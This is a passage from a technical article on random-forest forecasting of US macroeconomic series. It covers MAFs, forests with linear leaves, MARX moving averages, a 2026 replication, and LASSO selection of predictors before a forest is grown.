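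Goulet Coulombe takes the comparison as evidence that MAFs are useful. That is plausible, but the two forests also differ in other ways. The second adds common factors, a time trend and the target's own lags, and has fewer raw lags of everything else. The target's own lags may matter a good deal for inflation, because the raw columns apparently held changes in inflation rather than inflation itself.

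Another forest in the same experiment, with only nine columns (eight lags of the target and the trend), raises further doubts about the inflation result. Its relative RMSE for inflation was between 0.86 and 0.90 at every horizon, nearly as good as the forest with 1,041 columns, so compressing other series' lags can't have been essential. For unemployment, this forest was 15% to 60% worse than the AR. The large dataset clearly helped there, but the experiment doesn't separate the MAFs' contribution from that of the common factors, which had already worked well in forests for monthly unemployment.

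Ridge and LASSO, fitted to the same 1,041 columns, did about as well as the AR, with average relative RMSEs of 0.99 and 1.01. For unemployment one quarter ahead, both had a relative RMSE of 0.99, against the forest's 0.85. The forest's gains in this case seem to have come from combining the engineered columns with nonlinearity.

A monthly version of the experiment used 134 series and predicted average growth over 1 to 24 months for five targets, with industrial production in place of GDP and no interest rate. The new columns improved 19 of the 25 forecasts. For unemployment three months ahead, they reduced relative RMSE from 1.05 to 0.81. The most extreme case was the term spread one month ahead. The raw forest's RMSE was 3.5 times the AR's, worse than predicting the average spread of the past year, and the new columns reduced that ratio to 1.07. Housing starts forecasts again got worse at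 most horizons, so that exception is probably not due to the use of quarterly data.

### The cost of drawing a line with steps

Better columns reduce the number of splits that lags use up, but they don't remove the cost of approximating a straight line with steps. An autoregression with one lag shows how large that cost is:

$$y_{t+1}=\phi y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

If $y_t$ is spread evenly over its range and a tree has $K$ leaves of equal width, the steps miss a share $1/K^2$ of the variation in $\phi y_t$. Adding the error from estimating the $K$ leaf averages gives an expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of about

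$$\frac{\phi^2\sigma_y^2}{K^2}+\frac{K\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of $y_t$ and $\sigma^2$ that of the noise. More leaves make the steps finer but each average less reliable. With $\phi=0.7$ and $n=166$, the best choice is seven leaves, and the excess error is $0.062\sigma^2$. For least squares, which estimates only a slope and an intercept, it is $2\sigma^2/n$, or $0.012\sigma^2$.

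The tree's excess error is five times as large, although this raises total RMSE by only about 2%. The bigger problem is that the splits use up the data. With seven leaves, each has about 24 quarters. If a second predictor also has a linear effect, the tree needs 49 leaves with three or four quarters each. That leaves almost no data for finding a threshold or an interaction, which trees are good at. A forest does better than this single tree because averaging trees with different cut points smooths the steps, but all its trees draw on the same 166 quarters.

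Larger samples reduce the problem. *Modeling of time series using random forests* simulates an almost linear process with a slope of 0.5, and the forests' estimates approach the true line as the sample grows from 400 to 1,600 to 6,400 observations. Even 400 quarterly observations would take 100 years to collect.

### Forecasts outside the range of the past

A forest also can't predict a value above the highest past outcome. Goulet Coulombe argues that this made it nearly impossible for a plain forest to predict the rise in unemployment during the Great Recession.

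Because extreme outcomes are rare, averaging pulls a forest's forecasts towards the middle well before they reach the edge of the historical range. In the official figures, unemployment rose by about 1.7 percentage points in the first quarter of 1975 and by about 1.4 points in the worst quarter of the Great Recession. The later rise was within the historical range, but a forest could predict a rise that large only by putting nearly all its weight on one or two quarters from the 1970s. If it gave the first quarter of 1975 half the weight and spread the rest over quarters with an average rise of 0.5 points, it would predict a rise of 1.1 points.

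### A small regression in each leaf

Goulet Coulombe's answer to both limits is the Macroeconomic Random Forest, which fits a regression in each leaf instead of taking an average. The model is

$$y_{t+h}=x_t'\beta_t+e_{t+h},\qquad \beta_t=\mathcal{F}(S_t).$$

Here $x_t$ holds a constant and a few predictors with linear effects, such as two lags of the target, and $S_t$ holds the 1,041 columns on which the trees may split. The forest $\mathcal{F}$ determines the coefficients instead of predicting the target directly, so the coefficients can change with the state of the economy.

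The search for splits changes accordingly. In a node $l$, the algorithm looks for the column $j$ and cut point $c$ that solve

$$\min_{j,\,c}\left[\min_{\beta_1}\left\{\sum_{t\in l:\,S_{j,t}\le c}(y_{t+h}-x_t'\beta_1)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta_1\rVert^2\right\}+\min_{\beta_2}\left\{\sum_{t\in l:\,S_{j,t}>c}(y_{t+h}-x_t'\beta_2)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2\right\}\right].$$

The method fits a ridge regression on each side of every possible cut, adds up the squared errors and penalties, and keeps the cut with the lowest total. If $x_t$ contains only a constant and $\lambda$ is zero, each regression reduces to an average and the method becomes an ordinary random forest.

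Suppose a leaf contains four quarters in which the linear predictor is 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the outcomes are 0.1, 0.9, 2.1 and 2.9. An ordinary tree predicts the average outcome, 1.5, throughout the leaf. Least squares gives a slope of 0.96, so it forecasts 4.9 for a new quarter with a predictor value of 5, well above any outcome in the leaf. A ridge penalty on the slope with $\lambda=1$ lowers the slope to 0.8 and the forecast to 4.3. The regression fits the linear relationship without further splits and can extrapolate, which is useful only if the relationship continues. Goulet Coulombe credits extrapolation with part of the method's success in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021), a study of UK data.

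Regressions on a handful of quarters are unstable, so the method uses a ridge penalty and also includes in each leaf's regression the quarters close in time to those in the leaf. Quarters one step away get a weight $\zeta<1$ and those two steps away get $\zeta^2$, which makes the coefficients change more smoothly. Each tree uses 75% of the sample, drawn in two-year blocks.

Linear leaves also limit the depth of the trees. With five coefficients and at least two quarters per coefficient, every leaf needs at least ten quarters, so a tree grown on 124 quarters can have at most 12 leaves. Goulet Coulombe therefore recommends a short linear part. A predictor left out of it can still affect the forecast through the intercept, which varies across leaves as in an ordinary forest.

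### What the simulations found

Goulet Coulombe first tested the method on artificial series of 150 or 300 observations, holding back the last 40 for forecasts one to four steps ahead. The forests could split on eight lags and a trend, and the linear part contained the correct two lags. The benchmark was an oracle forecast that used the true law of motion of the coefficients.

When the data came from a plain autoregression, the AR model did best, as expected. The forest with linear leaves typically had an RMSE less than 10% above the oracle's, while the ordinary forest did poorly at both sample sizes. In another design, the series switched between two persistent regimes depending on whether its last value was positive. There the forest with linear leaves did almost as well as a threshold autoregression, which is built for that pattern. It did best when a switching process turned into a plain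 autoregression halfway through the sample. The ordinary forest improved with more data in that design, but its excess error was still at least twice that of the forest with linear leaves.

The advantage depends on persistence. In another simulation, where mainly the average level of the series changed, ordinary and linear leaves performed equally well. When Goulet Coulombe replaced the two useful lags in the linear part with random noise, the new method did about as well as an ordinary forest. A bad linear part therefore did little harm in these simulations, though he warns that it could do more if the intercept needed many splits.

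The simulations with a large dataset are closer to real forecasting. They used 400 training observations and about 100 columns, half of them noisy copies of a factor irrelevant to the target. The forest with linear leaves beat least squares and the ordinary forest in most of the six designs, and it lost only narrowly to least squares when the coefficients were constant.

### Linear leaves on real data

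The table averages relative RMSE over the five quarterly horizons. The autoregressive version has a constant and two lags of the target in each leaf. The factor version adds the latest values of the first two common factors. "Few columns" means eight lags of the target and the trend, and "many columns" means the set of 1,041.

| Target | Ordinary forest, few columns | Autoregressive leaves, few columns | Ordinary forest, many columns | Autoregressive leaves, many columns | Factor leaves, many columns |
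|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Unemployment | 1.39 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Inflation | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Term spread | 1.23 | 1.06 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Housing starts | 1.21 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Interest rate | 1.22 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| All targets | 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

With few columns, autoregressive leaves improved the forecasts of every target except inflation, which fits the argument that trees are inefficient at approximating persistence with steps. With many columns, the leaves no longer helped on average. The engineered columns apparently already provided most of what a regression on two lags could add, perhaps because series related to the target let the trees approximate its persistence in other ways.

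The forest with autoregressive leaves was still the safer choice. With many columns, its RMSE never exceeded the AR's in the 30 combinations of target and horizon, whereas the ordinary forest's did in four. Such consistency is unusual for a nonlinear model, and it may matter more to a forecaster than a small difference in averages.

### The rise in unemployment in 2008

The factor version's best result was for unemployment. One quarter ahead, its relative RMSE was 0.72, compared with 0.83 for the linear factor model and 0.85 for the ordinary forest on the same columns. It explained about 80% of the variation in the change in unemployment, and its forecasts rose together with unemployment in 2008, while the linear factor model's rose one or two quarters late. Two quarters ahead, the factor version predicted a much smaller rise than the actual one, but its forecasts still indicated a serious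 downturn. A year ahead, both it and the autoregressive version predicted rising unemployment.

The coefficients help explain why. Goulet Coulombe finds that the coefficient on the second common factor, which reflects forward-looking indicators, nearly doubles before recessions. A linear model uses one coefficient for all periods, so it overreacts to these indicators in calm times and underreacts before a recession. To check that the pattern did not depend on hindsight, Goulet Coulombe estimated the model on data up to mid-2007 and let later data drive the coefficients. The coefficient again grew in 2008.

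To see what drove this change, Goulet Coulombe fitted a small tree to the path of the coefficient. Its main split was on private-sector employment and the next was on a MAF of corporate bond yields. This suggests that the forest uses MAFs, though small changes in the path can alter which variables appear in a summary tree like this.

The evidence for this success is thinner than a 28% gain suggests. The test period contains one recession, and the difference from the AR is not statistically significant even at the 10% level. The much smaller gain of autoregressive leaves at the same horizon, 10%, is significant at the 1% level, presumably because it was spread over more quarters. The factor version's advantage also faded with the horizon, to 21% at one year and nothing at two. (The text of the paper reports gains of 25% to 30% at all horizons, which its table contradicts.)

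### Where the linear part did not help

For quarterly inflation, the ordinary forest on the new columns beat autoregressive leaves at four of the five horizons, and the coefficients can explain why. The estimated persistence of inflation had fallen sharply since the early 1980s and was closest to zero in the test period, so regressing on past inflation could add little. Lags also hardly mattered for GDP growth once the intercept could vary. The forecast was then in effect a changing average, which an ordinary forest already provides.

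Other failures came from a poor choice of linear predictors. For the interest rate one quarter ahead, the linear factor model's RMSE was 85% above the AR's. The forest with factor leaves, which allows the coefficients to change, reduced that gap to 29%. Performance also depended heavily on the target. A third version, with GDP growth, inflation and the interest rate in the leaves, was 23% better than the AR for the term spread one quarter ahead but 24% worse for unemployment.

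A simpler alternative is to fit an AR with two lags first and grow an ordinary forest on its residuals. This worked very well for the term spread a year ahead, with a relative RMSE of 0.61. It did very poorly for inflation one quarter ahead, at 1.23, probably because it imposed constant persistence on a series whose persistence had changed. *LGB+* calls committing to a linear part before growing the trees a gamble, and these results support that.

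Monthly inflation is the strongest case for linear leaves. For average inflation over the next 24 months, the ordinary forest on the new columns had an RMSE 12% above the AR's. Autoregressive leaves had an RMSE 29% below the AR's, and the version with few columns was 45% below. Linear leaves also beat a benchmark that many inflation models have failed to beat, which predicts the average inflation of the past 24 months and had an RMSE 14% below the AR's.

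The factor version also did well, with a ratio of 0.69 against 1.35 for the linear factor model. The factor version's coefficient on economic activity was close to zero in the 1990s and after 2008, but rose when housing was booming. The time trend and the MAFs of building permits and housing starts were among the columns that mattered most for the model. But the success of the version with few columns suggests that gradual change over time mattered more than the large dataset at the longest horizon.

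Goulet Coulombe reports that in a comparison of about 50 models for Canada and Québec, forests with linear leaves lowered RMSE by up to 32% relative to autoregressive benchmarks. The largest gains were mainly in forecasts one quarter ahead.

### Later theory for linear leaves

Goulet Coulombe offers simulations and forecasts but no proof that the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones. Masini and Medeiros (2025) prove convergence for a closely related method in *Balancing Flexibility and Interpretability*. Their forest also fits a regression in each leaf, using ordinary least squares without a penalty. Each tree uses half of its subsample to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the coefficients, so that the same noise doesn't influence both. They derive rates of convergence, show that the estimated coefficients are approximately normal in large samples, and construct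 tests of whether the coefficients vary at all.

Masini and Medeiros aim to measure how the effect of one variable depends on others, rather than to forecast. In simulations with 250 to 1,000 observations and at most five variables for the splits, their estimates were accurate, though somewhat less so as the number of variables grew. Their theory assumes independent observations, and they require fewer covariates than observations. Quarterly data with 1,041 columns and 166 rows meet neither condition. Splitting such a short sample in two would also leave too few observations in each half, which is why Goulet Coulombe rejects an earlier method that relies on splitting.

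## Comparing sixteen feature sets on monthly US data, 1980–2017

The quarterly experiment did not show which of the new columns improved the forecasts. To find out, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared 16 feature sets, each a different combination of columns, on monthly data in *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (2021). MARX, the set of averages of a series over its latest 1, 2, …, $P$ months, greatly improved the forest's short-horizon forecasts of production, employment and unemployment, but did little for most other targets.

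### Why the choice of columns matters

Suppose a forecaster replaces the predictors $X$ with $Z=XC$, where $C$ is an invertible matrix. Each new column is a weighted sum of old ones, and the change loses no information. If there are more rows than columns, least squares gives the same fitted values as before, because $C$ cancels:

$$Z(Z'Z)^{-1}Z'y=XC(C'X'XC)^{-1}C'X'y=X(X'X)^{-1}X'y .$$

Forecasts for new months don't change either.

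With ridge regression, they do. Ridge now penalises the coefficients $\theta$ on the new columns. Since $\beta=C\theta$, this is the same as solving the following problem in the original columns:

$$\min_\beta\;\lVert y-X\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert C^{-1}\beta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same as before, but the penalty is different, so choosing the columns means choosing which patterns of coefficients the method favours. This also holds for LASSO and any other method that shrinks or selects.

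### From a penalty on lags to moving averages

Ordinary ridge shrinks each lag's coefficient towards zero, regardless of the coefficients next to it. That is a strange assumption for monthly data, because if employment growth in May helps predict inflation, growth in March and April probably helps too, and by a similar amount. In 1973 the economist Robert Shiller proposed shrinking neighbouring lag coefficients towards each other instead.

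Take one series with lags $x_1$ (the latest month) to $x_P$ (the oldest). A penalty of this kind is

$$\lambda\left[\sum_{p=1}^{P-1}(\beta_p-\beta_{p+1})^2+\beta_P^2\right].$$

Now define $\theta_p=\beta_p-\beta_{p+1}$ for every lag but the oldest, and $\theta_P=\beta_P$. The penalty becomes $\lambda\sum_p\theta_p^2$, which is ordinary ridge. Each original coefficient is a sum, $\beta_p=\theta_p+\dots+\theta_P$, so the forecast becomes

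$$\sum_{p=1}^{P}\beta_p x_p=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2(x_1+x_2)+\dots+\theta_P(x_1+\dots+x_P).$$

Ordinary ridge on running sums therefore gives the same result as the special penalty on lags, without any change to the algorithm. Dividing each sum by its number of months gives MARX. If a series grew by 0.1% in the latest month, 0.4% the month before and 0.1% the month before that, its first three MARX columns are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2.

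A single observation shows the difference. Suppose the last three values of a series, latest first, are 3, 0 and 0, the outcome is 3, and $\lambda=1$. Ridge on the separate lags gives coefficients of 0.9, 0 and 0. The running sums are 3, 3 and 3, and ridge on these sums implies lag coefficients of 0.96, 0.64 and 0.32. For a new observation with values 0, 3 and 0, the model with separate lags forecasts 0 and the model with running sums forecasts 1.9.

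The order of the lags needs care. With the latest month first, the running sums of three lags are

$$\begin{pmatrix}z_1&z_2&z_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x_1&x_2&x_3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with ones on and above the diagonal. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues print the matrix with ones on and below the diagonal. Used with the same lag order, that matrix produces $x_1+x_2+x_3$, $x_2+x_3$ and $x_3$, which all contain the oldest month. Yet their text describes averages that all contain the latest month, so either the matrix or the lag order must be reversed. Both versions penalise the same differences between neighbours. They differ in which coefficient they pull towards zero: the oldest lag's in the version above, and the latest lag's in the printed one. The version above makes more sense for forecasting, since the oldest lag is usually the least informative.

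The paper calls the division by the number of months "just another linear transformation", but it also argues that such transformations matter. In ridge, using averages instead of sums multiplies the penalty on $\theta_p^2$ by $p^2$, unless the software rescales the columns first. In a forest, the division has no effect because rescaling a column leaves the possible splits unchanged.

### What the averages do for a tree

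The ridge derivation is only an analogy for a random forest, because trees have no lag coefficients. The authors justify the analogy by noting that averaging randomised trees produces ridge-like shrinkage, and they acknowledge that formal arguments are harder outside linear models. The original motivation for MAFs, that they reduce the number of splits a tree needs, is a more direct explanation.

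Suppose employment growth each month is either 0 or 0.3%, with equal probability, and production rises only when at least two of the past three months were strong. One split on the three-month average, at 0.15%, separates the two cases. With 240 months of data, each leaf has about 120 months. A tree given only the separate months needs five splits: one on the first month, one on the second month in each half, and one on the third month wherever the first two differ. Four of its six leaves have only about 30 months each, so the noise in their averages has four times the variance it has with 120 months.

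MARX has one column per lag, or 12 per series in this study. The forecaster could recover each month's value from the averages, so MARX discards no information. MAFs keep only two columns per series. With MARX, the number of months to average is therefore determined when the forest is fitted, rather than largely fixed in advance as it is with MAFs.

MARX also lies between growth rates and levels. The average of twelve monthly growth rates is one-twelfth of the growth over the year. For price indexes, which enter as changes in inflation, the average is one-twelfth of the change in monthly inflation since a year earlier.

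### The experiment

The ten targets are industrial production, employment, unemployment, income, consumption, retail sales, housing starts, the M2 money stock, consumer prices and producer prices. The forecasts are of average growth over 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 24 months, except for unemployment, where they are of the average change. The test period runs from January 1980 to December 2017, and the training sample starts in 1960 and grows over time.

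The sixteen feature sets draw on five kinds of columns: common factors, the transformed series with their lags ("raw series" from here on), MARX, MAFs, and levels, which are the series before any transformation to remove trends. Fourteen of the sets come from seven combinations, each used with and without common factors. The other two are factors alone and factors with levels. Every set also includes the target's own lags.

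In 2026, a replication by an open-source forecasting package, macroforecast's *Replicating Goulet Coulombe et al. (2021)*, reconstructed the columns from a file with 127 series:

| Feature set | Columns |
|---|---|
| Common factors | 117 |
| MAFs | 265 |
| MARX | 1,525 |
| Raw series | 1,651 |
| Factors, raw series, MARX and levels | 3,393 |

The training samples grow from 240 to 695 months, so any feature set that contains MARX or the raw series has more predictors than observations throughout.

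Five learning methods use these sets: elastic net, adaptive LASSO, linear boosting, boosted trees and the random forest. Linear boosting builds a linear model by adding a small regression on one predictor at a time. The forest has 200 trees, tries a third of the columns at each split and stops splitting at about five months per node. The authors did not tune the forest, but they re-estimated all the models every month.

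The RMSEs in this section are relative to the linear factor model, not the AR, so they are not comparable with those in the quarterly experiment. The AR has a relative RMSE of 1.08 for industrial production at three months.

### Which targets gained

The table gives the forest's relative RMSE for direct forecasts three months ahead.

| Target | Common factors | Raw series | MAFs | MARX | Factors and levels |
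|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Employment | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Income | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Consumption | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Retail sales | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Housing starts | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| M2 money stock | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
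| Consumer prices | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Producer prices | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.05 |

Replacing the raw series with MARX lowered RMSE by 12% to 17% for the first three targets. For the other seven, it changed RMSE by about 2% at most.

The authors also estimated the average effect of adding MARX, using the same kind of regression as in their earlier study of nonlinearity. With the forest, MARX raised pseudo-$R^2$ by 16 points for industrial production at three months and by 14 points for employment at six. The gain in direct forecasts shrank at longer horizons. For employment, MARX reduced the forest's relative RMSE from 1.15 to 0.92 at six months but only from 1.05 to 1.02 at twelve. At 24 months, it made direct forecasts of industrial production worse, with a relative RMSE of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the raw series.

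In direct forecasts, MARX hurt the linear methods more often than it helped them, except for prices and M2 at short horizons. For industrial production at three months, it raised the elastic net's relative RMSE from 0.98 to 1.13. These results fit poorly with the ridge derivation, which applies most closely to linear methods, and suggest that the forest gained mainly because MARX gave it better splits to choose from.

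MAFs usually did worse than MARX. The authors advise combining MAFs with the raw series, because MAFs give no special weight to the latest month. That helped only a little. For industrial production at three months, the combination had a ratio of 1.01, against 1.04 for MAFs alone and 0.86 for MARX. A more likely reason for the gap is that both MAFs summarise a full year, while MARX also includes averages over two or three months. MAFs did better at two years, where the best specification for four targets included them. For retail sales at that horizon, the forest's ratio was 0.82 with MAFs and 0.87 with MARX.

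Much of the gain from MARX came during and after recessions. For industrial production, the forest that combined factors, raw series and MARX gradually became more accurate than forests with only factors or only raw series, and its lead grew much larger with the Great Recession. Its employment forecasts had an RMSE 40% below the benchmark's around the 2001 recession, but the linear factor model was more accurate during the Great Recession.

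Levels helped with a few targets but were risky for others. They appear in the best specification for M2 at every horizon. In direct forecasts at twelve months, adding levels to common factors reduced the forest's ratio from 0.89 to 0.74 for M2, but raised it from 0.92 to 1.39 for unemployment and from 1.02 to 1.30 for employment. The harm probably arises because many levels trend upwards, so new months tend to land in the same end leaves as the last months of the training sample, whatever the state of the economy.

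To measure volatility, the authors also tried squares of the predictors and factors computed from those squares. These generally hurt the linear methods and had almost no effect on forests and boosted trees. Squaring preserves the order of positive values and reverses the order of negative ones, so it gives a tree few new ways to divide the data.

### Why factors alone did best for inflation

The forest with common factors alone gave the best forecasts of consumer and producer prices at most horizons. This seems to contradict Medeiros and colleagues, whose inflation forest made almost no use of factors. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that they forecast average inflation directly and tried factors without the raw series, whereas Medeiros and colleagues forecast single months and always included both factors and raw series.

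Their appendix suggests that the main difference is how the average is forecast. For direct forecasts of consumer prices over twelve months, the ratio was 0.85 with factors alone, 0.99 with the raw series and 1.00 with both. When they averaged the forest's separate predictions for each month, the ratios were 0.87, 0.88 and 0.88. Factors alone had a clear advantage only in direct forecasts, which the earlier study did not use for longer periods.

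### Direct and path-average forecasts

A direct model forecasts average growth over $h$ months by using that average as its outcome. The path-average approach fits $h$ models, one for each future month, and averages their forecasts. It takes more computation but also provides a forecast of growth in each month.

With least squares and the same predictors, the two approaches give identical forecasts, because the forecasts are linear in the outcomes. With ridge, let $y_j$ hold the growth rates $j$ months ahead. The path-average fit is

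$$\frac1h\sum_{j=1}^{h}Z(Z'Z+\lambda_jI)^{-1}Z'y_j ,$$

which equals the direct fit if every $\lambda_j$ is the same as the direct model's $\lambda$. When tuning picks a different penalty for each month, the two diverge. Forests diverge further because the outcomes determine where the trees split, so each month's forest can use different predictors.

The path-average approach should do better when different predictors matter for different months. Suppose growth next month depends on whether series A is high, and growth in the month after depends on whether series B is high. A tree for either month needs two leaves, but a tree for their average needs four. With twelve months and a different series for each, a tree for the average would need $2^{12}=4{,}096$ leaves to cover every combination. Averaging many trees reduces the problem, but learning one relationship with many predictors remains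 harder than learning several with few predictors each.

A persistent component common to all months favours the direct approach instead. Suppose this component has a variance of 0.1 and each month adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Averaging over twelve months cuts the noise variance to 0.083, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.1 to 1.2. A model of single months may miss such a weak signal.

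The table shows how the forest's relative RMSE at twelve months changed from direct to path-average forecasts.

| Target | Common factors | Raw series | MARX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.96 → 0.89 | 0.99 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.87 |
| Employment | 1.02 → 0.84 | 1.05 → 0.87 | 1.02 → 0.78 |
| Unemployment | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.82 |
| Income | 0.97 → 0.85 | 1.01 → 0.88 | 0.97 → 0.82 |
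| Consumption | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.94 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.84 |
| Retail sales | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.89 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.91 |
| Housing starts | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.88 | 0.93 → 0.89 |
| M2 money stock | 0.89 → 0.90 | 1.01 → 0.88 | 1.06 → 0.93 |
| Consumer prices | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.88 | 1.02 → 0.99 |
| Producer prices | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.97 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 1.02 |

Path averages helped the first five targets with all three feature sets. The authors report gains of up to about 30 points of pseudo-$R^2$ across all methods. For prices and M2, the best specifications at 6 to 12 months all use direct forecasts, but the table shows that path averages still helped the forest that used the raw series.

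MARX also looks better with path averages. For employment at twelve months, it has a clear advantage over the raw series, which it lacked in direct forecasts. It also helps the linear methods for some targets, so the finding that MARX suits only nonlinear methods doesn't extend to path averages. For industrial production at three months, for example, it lowers the elastic net's ratio from 1.00 to 0.91.

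For employment and income, the path-average forests relied on the target's own past more than twice as much as the direct forests did, and the important predictors changed with the month being forecast. The direct forecasts stayed close to the long-run average around recessions, while the path averages adjusted sooner to the slow recoveries. For consumer prices and M2, the two approaches used more similar predictors, and the target's own past accounted for about 75% of the total importance, which fits the idea that these series have a persistent component.

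Path averages did worse for several targets at the two-year horizon. With the raw series, the forest's ratio rose from 0.89 to 1.03 for industrial production and from 0.90 to 1.02 for unemployment.

These comparisons assume that both approaches use the same benchmark, the direct factor model. The appendix supports this assumption by printing the same benchmark errors for both. macroforecast concluded instead that the path-average ratios use a path-average factor model, because this brought its AR results closer to the published ones. But the published AR row in the path-average table is doubtful. At one month the two approaches are identical, yet the AR's ratio is 1.00 for all ten targets in that table and between 1.01 and 1.06 in the direct one. The row may show the path-average factor model relative to the direct one, which would explain the ratios of 1.00.

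### How much the winning specifications prove

The paper's main result is that the most accurate specification uses MARX, MAFs or levels for 47 of the 60 combinations of target and horizon. Of those 47 specifications, 38 are nonlinear, including 26 random forests.

The count of 47 out of 60 is not evidence that the new columns help, because 13 of the 16 feature sets contain MARX, MAFs or levels, and picking sets at random would give about 49. The counts for the methods are more informative. Two of the five learning methods are nonlinear, so picking methods at random would give about 19 nonlinear winners out of 47, about 9 of them random forests.

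MARX appears in all 20 winning specifications for industrial production, employment, unemployment and income at horizons from one month to a year, although only 6 of the 16 feature sets contain it. This is stronger evidence for MARX than the overall count. The 20 cases are not independent, because the four targets move together and the horizons overlap, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck.

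The winners' relative RMSEs are likely to be too low. Beyond one month, each winner is the best of 160 specifications: five methods, 16 feature sets and two ways of forecasting the average. If all 160 were equally good and their ratios differed only by independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest would be about 0.05 below the average. Real forecasts are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but many winners lead by very little. For industrial production at six months, the winning forest with MARX has a ratio of 0.83, and so do two linear methods that use factors and levels.

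In the appendix's twelve-month results, choosing the best specification for each target in hindsight gives an average ratio of 0.82 over the ten targets. Using path-average forests for every target gives 0.88 with common factors and 0.89 with either MARX or the raw series. Some of the gap is real, because different targets need different features, but a forecaster in 1980 could not have known which ones. MARX is not a better default than common factors at this horizon, because its gains for production and employment came with losses for prices.

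### The 2026 replication

The macroforecast developers rebuilt the experiment by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues from its published description. They found no complete official code for the study. Because the paper doesn't identify its version of FRED-MD, they used the January 2018 file. They ran the two benchmark models, and forests with four of the feature sets, for every target and horizon, with both direct and path-average forecasts.

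At one month, their relative RMSEs differed from the published ones by about 0.03 on average. The gap grew with the horizon and reached about 0.16 at 24 months, as large as many of the gains in the original study.

Even at one month, individual results agree less well with the published ones than the average does. For industrial production, the factor model's RMSE matched the published value of 0.006. But the forest with MARX had a relative RMSE of 0.98 instead of the published 0.93, and its advantage over the factor model was not statistically significant ($p=0.46$). The forest with factors and levels also had a relative RMSE of 0.98, compared with a published 0.94.

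The developers attribute most of the remaining gap to differences between forest programs. They used Python's scikit-learn, and their page names both R and MATLAB as the original software, although the paper's appendix points to MATLAB. Different forest programs can't explain the whole gap, because the AR results also diverged at long horizons and an AR model uses no forest. The developers acknowledge the AR discrepancy and suggest that it comes from differences in implementation. The doubtful AR row in the path-average tables may also account for some of it.

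In the developers' first version of the replication, two feature sets required a series on new orders that starts only in 1992, so the software scored every model on 1992–2017 without a warning. Fixing this reduced the average gap from about 0.11 to 0.09 for the models that cover the full period.

None of the four forests in the replication uses the raw series alone or common factors alone, so the replication doesn't test the study's main result for forests, the large gain from replacing lags with their moving averages.

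## Selecting predictors with LASSO before growing the forest

Averages and factors give a forest better predictors to split on, but a dataset with thousands of predictors still contains many useless ones. Targeting uses LASSO to remove some of them before the forest is grown. Borup and colleagues analyse this step in theory and test it on US data. They find that it makes individual trees more accurate but also more alike, so the benefit depends on how many predictors the forecaster keeps.

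The idea of selecting predictors first comes from factor models. Jushan Bai and Serena Ng found in 2008 that common factors forecast better when they summarise only predictors related to the target. Borup and colleagues apply this idea to forests. They regress the target on all the predictors with LASSO and adjust the penalty until the desired number have nonzero coefficients. They then discard the coefficients and grow an ordinary forest on the selected predictors.

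### How often a split uses a strong predictor

Let $\rho_n$ be the probability that a given split uses a strong predictor, meaning one that enters the true regression function. Theorem 1 bounds it from both sides:

$$P(2\delta_n<C^*)\;\le\;\rho_n\;\le\;P(\text{the random draw contains a strong predictor}).$$

The upper bound says that a tree can't split on a strong predictor that the random draw has left out. With $p$ candidates, $s$ of them strong, and $m$ drawn at each split, it equals

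$$1-\binom{p-s}{m}\Big/\binom{p}{m}\;\approx\;1-\left(1-\frac{m}{p}\right)^{s}.$$

| Candidates | Strong | mtry | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 14 (a third) | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 667 (a third) | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 44 (square root) | 0.105 |
| 200, after targeting | 5 | 67 (a third) | 0.87 |
| 200, after targeting | 5 | 14 (square root) | 0.31 |

The bound depends almost entirely on the share of predictors drawn at each split. Useless columns hardly affect it when mtry is a third of the number of predictors. If mtry is the square root of that number, the share shrinks as columns are added, and with 2,000 candidates about nine splits in ten have no strong predictor available. The square root is the default in R's ranger package, so an economist who keeps it on a large macroeconomic dataset has much more to gain from targeting, or from simply raising mtry, than one who draws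 a third.

The lower bound concerns draws that include a strong predictor. A cut's true gain is the reduction in squared error it would bring with unlimited data, and its estimated gain is the reduction computed from the sample. The largest gap between the two, over all predictors and cuts, is $\delta_n$, and the largest true gain among the strong predictors in the draw is $C^*$. A weak predictor's true gain is zero, so its estimated gain is at most $\delta_n$. The best strong predictor's estimated gain is at least $C^*-\delta_n$. If $C^*$ exceeds $2\delta_n$, the tree must therefore split on a strong predictor.

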